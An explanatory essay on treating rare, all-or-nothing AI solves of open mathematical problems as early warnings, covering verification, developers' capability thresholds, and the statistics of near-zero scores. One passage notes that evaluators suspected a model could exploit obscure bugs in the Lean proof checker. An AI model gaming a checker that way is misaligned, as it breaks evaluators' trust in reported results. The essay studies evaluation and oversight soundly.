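# Rare, all-or-nothing solutions of open problems as early-warning signals of AI capability

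## Open problems as tests, and what an early warning has to do

An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has solved. Mathematics has thousands of them, a few old and famous but most known only to specialists. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to solve some of these problems, first one at a time and then in bulk, and evaluators began to use open problems as tests. In these tests, a *solve* is an accepted proof, disproof or construction that settles the whole problem. Anything less counts as a failure, including an argument that is wrong only in its last step.

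Solving an open problem is strong evidence of what an AI system can already do. But developers and governments often want notice of a capability before it arrives, so that they have time to prepare. Solves of the hardest problems were rare for most of the record, and a count of them stays at zero until it jumps. Whether anyone can use such a count as a warning depends on how the tests work and what the warning is for.

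### Accepting a solution without an answer key

An exam comes with an answer key. An open problem has none, so evaluators have to check the answer itself.

The easiest check is to run a computer program that tests a constructed object. This suits problems where the object is hard to find but easy to test. For example, one problem in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI released in early 2026, is to find a polynomial of degree 23, with integer coefficients, whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries (the Mathieu group M23). A program can quickly work out whether a candidate has the right symmetries, but nobody knows how to find one that does, and heavily optimised search doesn't find one either.

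Other problems require a construction that works for every positive integer, and no program can test infinitely many cases. For these, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm and runs it on integers that are too large for search and for which nobody has a construction. Passing is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but does not prove it. A checker may also accept an object that satisfies the problem as stated but lacks the idea the mathematician was hoping for.

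When a solution is a proof, there is no object for a program to test. One option is to write the proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. If Lean accepts it, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. Epoch AI decided against Lean when it launched its benchmark because many fields had no formal foundations in Lean yet, and a solution might need concepts that nobody had formalised, even where the question was easy to write down. Epoch AI also suspected that Lean had obscure bugs that a model could exploit.

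The remaining option is to have experts read the proof. Mathematicians mostly publish in prose, which is slow to referee, and even experts make mistakes when they do it. Epoch AI did not trust AI systems to referee advanced material reliably.

How a solution is checked affects how soon it can serve as a warning. A program can check a solution almost at once, while referees may need months to check a long proof. Until they finish, nobody can be sure that the number of solved problems is still zero.

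### Why evaluators turned to unsolved problems

Open problems are used as tests mainly because the older tests became saturated, meaning that every strong system scores near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them. According to Epoch AI, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI systems in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, they were solving problems designed so that only top experts could solve them.

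Memorisation was another worry. AI systems train on enormous amounts of text, so a good score on published problems may partly reflect recall. An open problem has no known solution to recall, although an obscure older result may already contain most of the answer, a possibility Epoch AI flagged in advance. This protection ends when the problem is first solved, because the solution is published and later systems can look it up. For that reason, Epoch AI removes solved problems from its collection, and nobody can use them to compare a newer system with an older one.

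Solving an open problem means doing something no expert has managed. Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who contributed problems to guess how long the person best placed to solve each one would need, working full time, to have an even chance of success. The guesses ranged from one to four weeks up to three to ten years, although the mathematicians stressed that these might be no better than noise. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath: Open Problems*, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own by July 2026. One contribution was on the unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

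Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because the object sought may not exist or may be too large for the checker to certify. Epoch AI aimed for problems that its contributors thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, though the contributors were often very unsure of these estimates. Some zeros on such a test may therefore not reflect a lack of AI capability.

### Thresholds, alarms and lead time

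An early warning is a measurement that changes before a capability of concern arrives, early enough to act on. The time between the warning and the capability's arrival is the lead time. A warning system fails when a capability arrives with no warning or one that came too late to be useful (a missed alarm), or when a warning comes and the capability does not follow (a false alarm). Making an alarm more sensitive reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the policymaker's version of this trade-off as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

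A capability threshold marks the point at which a capability counts as having arrived. It is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer plans to change what it does. Most of the company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, contain such thresholds, and the companies check their evaluation results against them.

Google's policy shows how much can depend on an early warning. In May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) committed to running "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Below each critical level, Google sets an alert threshold to signal that a model may reach that level before the next full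 assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google's staff judge how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts where needed, and draw up a response. The response usually includes stronger protection against theft of the model and more safeguards on its use. If the model does reach the critical level, Google may not release it until an internal governance body has accepted a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the AI research levels, the same condition applies to high-risk uses inside Google.

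Google gives no formula for the safety buffer, its name for the gap between the alert line and the critical level, but the minimum size is easy to calculate. Suppose ability rises by *g* points a month, assessments come *T* months apart, and engineers need *M* months to build new safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just under the alert line at one assessment, gains *gT* points by the next, and gains another *gM* while the engineers work. The alert line must therefore sit at least *g*(*T* + *M*) points below the critical level. With 2 points a month, quarterly assessments and four months of engineering, the buffer must be at least 14 points. If progress speeds up, the old buffer becomes too small, and Google allows for this by testing more often or moving the line.

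The calculation needs a measure that can register progress below the threshold, and ability that rises at a fairly steady rate. Neither is guaranteed. The *Risk Report* (2026) from the AI developer Anthropic lists, among the limitations of its own assessment, the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly as models scale up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits tied partly to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which can shift by small amounts as models improve. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models cut words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, so a naive comparison per piece would make them look closer to any fixed limit. A graded measure can still show gradual improvement, even if it is hard to compare across developers.

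OpenAI had to act on a real warning in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development for models at the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a then-unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and monitored all agentic uses of the model, including during training. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

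The true lead time was probably shorter than those 25 days. Astra's own test results had prompted the first announcement, and the second rested on further evaluations, so the interval mostly measures how long OpenAI took to become sure. The warning was useful because OpenAI followed a rule of acting once it could no longer exclude the capability, without waiting for proof that the model had it.

A rule like that depends heavily on the evidence used to rule a threshold out. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Under Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to meet the threshold is if the company observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. In November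 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected rather than what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the company's successive securities filings and found an admission that Anthropic had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. As Zinner points out, by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it.

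None of Google's critical levels concerns mathematics itself, so open problems serve as indirect evidence of research ability. Epoch AI hopes that progress on them will help track "research taste", the ability to pick a promising direction, but grants that mathematics, like chess, may be unusually easy for machines. If progress on open problems does reflect research ability, a developer might well want to cite a score of zero on hard ones as evidence that its model cannot automate research.

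### Ten famous problems

Suppose an institute picks ten famous open problems. Once a year, it gives the strongest AI system available one attempt at each problem, meaning one run within a fixed budget. Over four years, the systems solve 0, 0, 0 and 4 of the problems.

In year three, a reader of these scores knew only that no system had solved any of the ten problems, with one attempt at each, on the days of the tests. The reader did not know whether the systems were improving. Three zeros are equally consistent with a system that cannot make a start on any of the problems and with one that has most of a proof for four of them but keeps failing at one step. The reader also could not tell from the scores whether the system of year three was a single lemma short or the decisive advance came eleven months later.

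A different alarm rule doesn't help. If the institute raises the alarm at a score of zero, it does so in years one, two and three, with no more reason each time than the last. If it waits for the first solve, it raises the alarm in year four, when the system can already solve famous problems. The lead time is then zero at best, and with yearly tests the capability may be almost twelve months old before anyone tests for it. Raising the alarm after the third zero would have worked in this case, but the alarm would have come in year three whatever the systems could do.

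The four solves could themselves be a warning of a later capability. If automated AI research arrives two years after AI solves famous problems, the solves in year four give two years' notice. Using them this way requires knowing the order in which the capabilities arrive and roughly how far apart they are, and neither can be learned from four yearly scores.

Each remedy is meant to provide a measurement that can change while the score is still zero. An evaluator can give the system many attempts at each problem and record how often it succeeds and what a success costs. Partial credit, a score for a result that advances a problem without settling it, would distinguish a near miss from no progress. A subproblem ladder, a series of easier questions leading to one hard target, would show how far towards the target a system gets. A difficulty-stratified set sorts separate problems into levels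 of difficulty, so a system can solve problems on the easy levels while it still solves none on the hard ones. A conjecture pool is a large collection of open conjectures that a system attempts under the same conditions, so the solve rate (problems solved divided by problems attempted) can rise in small steps.

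## What zero, one or two solves can show

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a real test much like the invented institute's ten famous problems. Five AI models attempted the same 68 open problems, once each, on a fixed budget. One model solved two problems and the other four solved none. Scores like these are poor evidence of how often a model can solve hard problems, and they don't show which of two models is better. But they may be strong evidence that an ability exists, depending on how hard the solved problems were.

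### The test and its price correction

Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists 1,217 of them, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Some of the problems have become central to whole subfields, while others attracted little attention and turned out to be easy once somebody tried. For the test, Bloom picked the 68 that seemed to him the most interesting and difficult. Each had to be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Bloom roughly estimates that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard before the test.

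Epoch AI did use Lean for this benchmark. A model must write a complete formal proof of the conjecture or of its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. Only a conjecture that Lean's axioms cannot settle either way would be impossible. But a model may find a correct argument and then fail to formalise it. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its proof took 18 pages of ordinary prose. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked.

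Each model worked alone on a computer without network access. It had Lean, computer algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. An attempt ended when the model solved the problem or had used $300 or 72 hours. A separate program checked that the model had proved exactly the official statement, then replayed the whole proof.

Both solves came from a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It disproved problem 74, on infinite graphs, for $218, and proved problem 126, on the prime factors of sums, for $247. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved no problems.

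Astra solved a third problem in the same run by disproving problem 1, which dates from 1931, but this solve was excluded because it cost $405. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that the software stopped at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every attempt at the real prices and kept only the solves that had cost $300 or less.

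The correction is reasonable, since an attempt that fails with $550 would normally fail with $300 too, but it isn't exact. Astra could look up its spending, and when it had really spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. The model paced itself by that figure and might have worked differently with the true one. The score also depends heavily on the cap. The same run would have scored zero with a cap of $200 and three with a cap of $405.

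### The solve rates that fit the score

Two solves in 68 attempts is a rate of 2.9%. To see how far the true rate could be from that, suppose each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval excludes only values of *p* that would make the result very unlikely.

The upper end is the value of *p* at which two or fewer solves would have a probability of only 2.5%:

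(1 − *p*)⁶⁸ + 68*p*(1 − *p*)⁶⁷ + 2,278*p*²(1 − *p*)⁶⁶ = 0.025

The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two solves, and 2,278 is the number of ways to choose two problems from 68. The solution is *p* = 10.2%. The lower end is the value at which two *or more* solves would have a probability of 2.5%:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁸ − 68*p*(1 − *p*)⁶⁷ = 0.025

This gives *p* = 0.36%. Astra's score is therefore consistent with a true solve rate anywhere from one in 280 to one in 10. Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by 3% to estimate an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solve. Dividing $300 by the two ends of the interval instead gives about $3,000 and more than $80,000. Counting problem 1 would raise the score by half, but the interval would shift only to 0.9% to 12.4%.

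For the four models that solved nothing, the lower end is zero. The upper end is 5.3%, the solve rate *p* at which the probability of 68 failures in a row, (1 − *p*)⁶⁸, falls to 2.5%. Since a rate can't be below zero, many statisticians put the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end, which lowers it to 4.3%. A score of zero is compatible with a solve rate of about 5%, which is higher than the rate Astra achieved.

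The second convention has a well-known shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* failures and no successes. For 68 failures this gives 4.4%. The rule comes from taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3.

A developer that wants to rule out a capability can use the same rule in reverse. To show with 95% confidence that a solve rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 attempts without a single success. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000, which would cost about $900,000 at $300 per attempt. Even then, a model with a true rate just under 0.1% would occasionally produce a solve for anyone able to pay for thousands of attempts.

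The usual error bars on such scores hide this uncertainty. The results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), gives error bars of one standard error either way. For a pass/fail score *p* on *n* problems, the usual formula for the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 2.0 percentage points for Astra. For a score of zero, the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, as if the rate were known perfectly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn about this failure in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. This approximation is poor when there are few problems and the score is near 0% or 100%. For Astra, it produces a 95% interval from −1.1% to 7.0%, which includes negative solve rates.

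Bowyer and colleagues also find the exact interval somewhat too wide in practice. They prefer either a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 or a Bayesian interval. Wilson's formula gives 0.8% to 10.1% for Astra, so a better method doesn't narrow the range much.

The interval is also hard to interpret. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, and the score as an estimate of skill on that population. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures by hand, so the population is at best the set of problems Bloom might have chosen. An evaluator who cares only about these 68 doesn't need such a population, but then the interval should cover only chance variation between runs, not the uncertainty from sampling problems.

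The conjectures aren't fully independent either. Three of them give different answers (5, 6 and 7) to how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour, so proving one would disprove the other two. Seven others concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that one new insight might settle all seven, though they would find it very surprising.

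Statisticians measure this loss of information by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of problems in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within it. Dividing *m* by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent problems. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a *ρ* of about 0.74 for school mathematics questions generated from the same template, but about 0.04 for programming tasks taken from the same code repository. The seven Sidon problems would be equivalent to 1.3 independent problems at 0.74, and to 5.6 at 0.04. There are too few solves to measure *ρ* for open problems. If it is positive, the true interval for Astra is wider than the one calculated above.

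### Two solves against none

In the results table, Astra looks better at these problems than Claude Fable 5.1. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

Astra and Fable 5.1 made 68 attempts each, and Astra produced the only two solves. If the models were equally good, any two of the 136 attempts were equally likely to be the successful ones. The chance that the first solve was Astra's is then 68/136, and the chance that the second was too is 67/135, which gives a 0.248 chance of both. Fable 5.1 was equally likely to get both, so the two-sided *p*-value is 0.50. In other words, one of two equally good models would get both solves about half the time. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when the *p*-value is below 0.05, which would have required six solves by Astra and none by Fable 5.1.

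The other four models together failed 272 times. If all five models are equally good, the chance that both solves come from the same model, whichever it is, is about 20%. The chance that both come from Astra is 4%, which makes combining the other four look more promising, but this figure overstates the evidence because Astra was singled out only after the results were in.

A high *p*-value doesn't mean that the models are equal. Bowyer and colleagues prefer to calculate the probability that one model has the higher true rate. Their method gives an 88% probability that Astra's rate is higher than Fable 5.1's, assuming that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand. Other tests also favour Astra. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, against 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162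 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and set a record on the index's mathematics version. Astra is probably better at mathematics, but most of the evidence comes from tests on which all the models can solve something.

Ordinary leaderboards have this problem too. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, re-analysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

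Comparing two models problem by problem usually makes a test more sensitive, because both models face the same problems and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could. Pairing alone doesn't change the result for Astra and Fable 5.1. The two models had different results on only two problems, both in Astra's favour. If each difference were equally likely to favour either model, both would favour the same model half the time, so the *p*-value is again 0.5.

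Pairing would be more useful for comparing Astra with a successor. If the evaluator had only the totals, the successor would have to solve 10 of the 68 problems to be significantly better than Astra, which solved 2, under Fisher's test. Under a paired test, 8 would be enough if they included the two that Astra solved.

An evaluator who wants early warning would like to notice smaller changes than that, such as a doubling of the solve rate from 3% to 6%. The probability that a test detects a real change of a given size is its statistical power, and evaluators commonly aim for 80%. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions required. For pass/fail scores from two separate samples it becomes:

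*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.03 and *p*₂ = 0.06, the bracket is 0.0855 and the squared difference is 0.0009, so *n* is about 750 problems per model. This is eleven times as many as FrontierMath Erdős contains, and more than the 652 Erdős problems that were open when Bloom made the selection. At $300 per attempt, testing one model could cost $225,000.

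Testing both models on the same problems reduces the number of problems needed to detect a doubling in solve rate from 3% to 6%. In the most favourable case, where the better model solves everything the weaker one does, about 250 problems would be enough. With 68 problems and Fisher's test, an evaluator would detect the doubling only about 4% of the time.

### How much one hard problem is worth

In an example with different assumptions, Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. The difficulty of the questions also matters.

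The result of a pass/fail problem has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the AI's chance of solving it. In the Rasch model, the simplest standard model of test scores, each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so the chance of success rises with ability at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*) per unit. The information that a problem gives about ability is this rate squared, divided by the variance, which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when the AI has an even chance of success and 0.029 when its chance is 3%.

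When a model's chance of solving a problem is near zero, even a large improvement in ability has little effect on the result. One problem that a model has an even chance of solving gives as much information about its ability as 8.6 problems that it has a 3% chance of solving. The 68 conjectures together gave about as much information about Astra's ability as eight problems that it had an even chance of solving would have.

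Detecting an improvement also takes more problems when success is rare. A model that goes from solving 3% of problems to solving 6% has roughly doubled its odds of success. On problems it had even odds of solving, the same improvement would raise its success rate from 50% to 67%. Detecting the change with 80% power would take about 750 problems per model in the first case and about 120 in the second.

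### Why one solve can outweigh many failures

An evaluator may care more about whether a model can solve such problems at all than about its solve rate. A success and a failure provide very different amounts of evidence on that question.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model can solve important open problems, and suppose that a model with this ability solves 3% of those it attempts. A model without it produces an accepted solution only by a fluke, say once in 10,000 attempts. The checker could be faulty, for example, or the solution could have leaked into the training data.

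The odds that the model has the ability start at 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, a result multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model has the ability, divided by its probability if the model doesn't.

- After a solve, the ratio is 0.03/0.0001 = 300. The odds become 300 to 9, and the probability that the model has the ability rises from 10% to 97%.
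- After a failure, the ratio is 0.97/0.9999, or about 0.97. The odds become 0.97 to 9, and the probability falls from 10% to 9.7%.

A failure is weak evidence because both kinds of model fail nearly every time. On these figures, 188 failures would cancel out the evidence from one solve.

If a capable model would solve 3% of the problems, 68 failures lower the probability that a model has the ability from 10% to 1.4%. If it would solve only one in 200, the same failures lower the probability only to 7.4%. Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, including solutions from any source, so the four zeros in September were a poor basis for concluding that AI could do little with this list.

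A single solve can serve as an existence proof, the term Epoch AI uses for results such as the one on the unit distance problem. One true example is enough to show that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics, and no number of later failures can refute that. A developer doesn't need to wait for a statistically reliable solve rate to reach this conclusion, because that rate measures how often AI succeeds.

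### Was the problem really hard?

The 97% depends on the assumption that flukes are very rare. Lean is unlikely to accept a faulty proof, and the models had no published solutions to memorise. But a model without the supposed ability could still solve a problem that was easier than it looked. Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until somebody solves it. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that even famously difficult ones may need only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

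Suppose one conjecture in a hundred has an easy solution that people have overlooked and that any strong model would find. A model without the ability would then solve 1% of the problems, while a model with it would solve about 4% (the easy 1% plus 3% of the rest). The likelihood ratio for a solve would drop from 300 to about 4.

The table gives the probability that a model has the ability under each assumption, starting from 10%.

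| Result | Fluke in 1 attempt in 10,000 | Overlooked easy solution for 1 problem in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 68 failures | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| One solve in one attempt | 97% | 31% |
| Two solves in 68 attempts | over 99.9% | 19% |

The failures count the same in both columns, but the solves count for only a small fraction as much in the second. Under the second assumption, a model without the ability would have an even chance of solving at least one of the 68 problems. Astra's result would then raise the probability that it has the ability only from 10% to 19%, because its 66 failures offset most of the evidence from its two solves.

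Bloom had reasons to take seriously the possibility that a problem has an easy solution people have overlooked. Before this benchmark, Bloom criticised the use of the Erdős website as a measure of AI progress, partly because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. Bloom tried to avoid this with the 68 conjectures, most of which had received much attention over several decades. Bloom expected any solution to contain important new ideas "with high probability", but said this was not certain.

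The solutions to problems 74 and 126 don't settle the matter. Problem 74 is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges, and how many colours are needed so that joined points always have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether a graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was very close to needing only two, and suspected that it could. Astra proved that three colours are always enough for the whole graph if the parts are close enough to needing two.

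Problem 126 is about the number of primes that divide at least one sum of two numbers from any set of *n* whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán showed in the 1930s that this count grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*, a much stronger result than Erdős had asked for.

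Neither argument needs advanced theory, so a sceptic may suspect that the problems were easier than their reputation suggested. But finding a short argument that specialists have missed for decades may be the kind of ability an evaluator wants to know about.

If the four models that failed each had a 50% chance of finding and formalising a solution to each problem, all eight of their attempts would fail only once in 256 times. The real figure is higher because the models learn from much the same texts, so their failures aren't independent. Still, the solutions probably weren't easy for every strong model to find in August 2026. Luck in a single run also doesn't explain Astra's success well, since it solved both problems again each time Epoch AI let it retry them.

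The test's format also favours short, elementary solutions. A model that found another 18-page argument like the one for the unit distance problem could easily use up its $300 budget formalising the background theory in Lean. The test may therefore have missed solutions that rely on more theory, which could partly explain why Astra's two solves are elementary.

Mathematicians have to study a proof before it becomes clearer how much weight the solve deserves. Epoch AI expects to learn which problems require new theory only by analysing their solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom describe their summaries of Astra's proofs as placeholders until experts write fuller accounts, and say it can take time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. Astra took 15 hours for one solve and 16 for the other. Anyone who wanted to treat the solves as a warning had to decide whether to do so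 before mathematicians had worked out how hard the problems were.

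## Why a pass/fail score shows no trend before the first solve

AI systems can improve steadily for years while their score on a set of open problems stays at zero. If a solve needs many things to go right at once, most of the improvement happens before the score rises above zero.

### A proof as a chain of steps

Suppose a proof needs *k* steps and a system gets each one right with probability *q*. If the steps are independent and one wrong step ruins the proof, the chance of a complete proof is *q*ᵏ. For a proof of 50 steps:

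| Chance of getting a step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of a complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% |

Going from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the error rate, and so does going from 0.90 to 0.95. On a test of 68 such problems, the first improvement would raise the average score from almost zero to 0.35 solves, so the system would still score zero 70% of the time. The second would raise the average to about five solves, and the last step in the table, to 0.99, would raise it to 41.

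Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate the longest task a system can complete with a given chance of success. For a 50% chance, the length is ln 0.5 / ln *q*, which is about 7 steps when *q* is 0.90, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. They state that the formula assumes every step has the same, independent chance of success and the system never corrects a mistake.

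When steps don't succeed or fail independently, their average reliability can be a very misleading guide to how many proofs a system will complete. If a system gets steps right 99% of the time on half of the problems and 81% of the time on the other half, its average is 90%. With independent steps, that average would mean completing about 0.5% of 50-step proofs. The system would instead complete about 30%, nearly all of them on the problems where its steps are 99% reliable.

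Real agents seem to have uneven reliability of this kind. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute a human would need for the task, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves of success against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs are more informative. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent's chance of success on a particular task therefore tends to be close to zero or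 one, even when its average over many tasks is in between.

The number of steps is uncertain too. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the reliability of a long text depends on a few decision points, and that only 5% to 10% of its tokens (the pieces of words that a model writes) depend on distant context. If only five of the 50 steps in a proof could realistically go wrong, a system with a 90% chance of getting each of those right would succeed 59% of the time.

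### What repair changes

A system that can find and fix its own mistakes doesn't need to get every step right on the first try. If it repairs a fraction *r* of its wrong steps, its effective reliability per step is 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). With *q* at 0.90, repairing half the errors gives 0.95, and repairing 90% of them gives 0.99. The chance of completing the 50-step proof rises from 0.5% to 8% and then 61%, although the system makes as many mistakes on the first try as before.

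Lean makes part of this easy by rejecting false steps immediately. But it also accepts true lemmas that don't help complete the proof, so the system has to detect a bad strategy on its own.

Agents have often been poor at repairing errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often repair works. *When to Intervene?* (2026) compares 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Easier tasks may also have errors that are easier to fix, so repair may not explain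 the whole difference. Still, partial repair doesn't seem to have helped, as the chain model would predict.

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total, telling them at each turn which number to look up in a supplied dictionary. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, models made more errors later. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. The effect matters for a system that relies on repairing its errors, but not in a strict chain, where the first error already ruins the proof.

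### The success curve and its floor

The Rasch model from the previous section produces a similar flat line without any assumption about steps. If *a* is the system's ability and *d* is the problem's difficulty, the chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

This is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. Its slope, *P*(1 − *P*), is largest when ability equals difficulty and approaches zero at both ends. When ability is seven units below difficulty, the slope is about 1/270 of its maximum.

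In the following example, a system gains one unit of ability every year and attempts each of 68 equally difficult problems once a year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Chance per problem | Average number of solves | Chance of scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 0.09% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 2 | −6 | 0.25% | 0.17 | 85% |
| 3 | −5 | 0.67% | 0.46 | 63% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 5 | −3 | 4.7% | 3.2 | 4% |
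| 6 | −2 | 12% | 8.1 | under 0.1% |
| 7 | −1 | 27% | 18 | under 0.1% |

The first three scores have about an even chance of all being zero. This is a floor effect, the loss of information that occurs when a test is so hard that nearly every score is zero. Yet the chance of solving a problem, *P*, rises by a factor of about 2.7 in each of the early years. Far below the middle of the curve, *P* is close to e^(*a* − *d*), so its logarithm rises in a straight line from the start. An evaluator who could measure success rates of one in a thousand would see the trend in year one.

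Real problems differ in difficulty, which spreads the rise over a longer period. A problem can also become easier. If a mathematician publishes a useful lemma, a system may solve the problem the next year without having improved.

### The dispute over abrupt abilities

AI researchers argued about jumps like these before AI systems were solving open problems. By 2022, they had reported many abilities that larger language models had and small ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models. They called these abilities emergent.

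Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They explained these jumps with the chain model, treating each token as a step. If the chance of getting one token right improves smoothly with model size, the chance of getting a whole answer right can stay near zero and then rise sharply. They noted that tokens aren't independent, but found that treating them as independent reproduced the published curves well.

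Researchers tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on arithmetic. For answers of four or five digits, the share that were exactly correct appeared to jump as models grew. When they scored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that the small models' accuracy was low but not zero.

In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, at most 5 of 39 scoring methods showed possible emergence. Two all-or-nothing methods accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed by hand. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose in image models that were improving smoothly. They gave credit only if a model classified every image in a group correctly, or only if its error in reproducing an image was below a cutoff.

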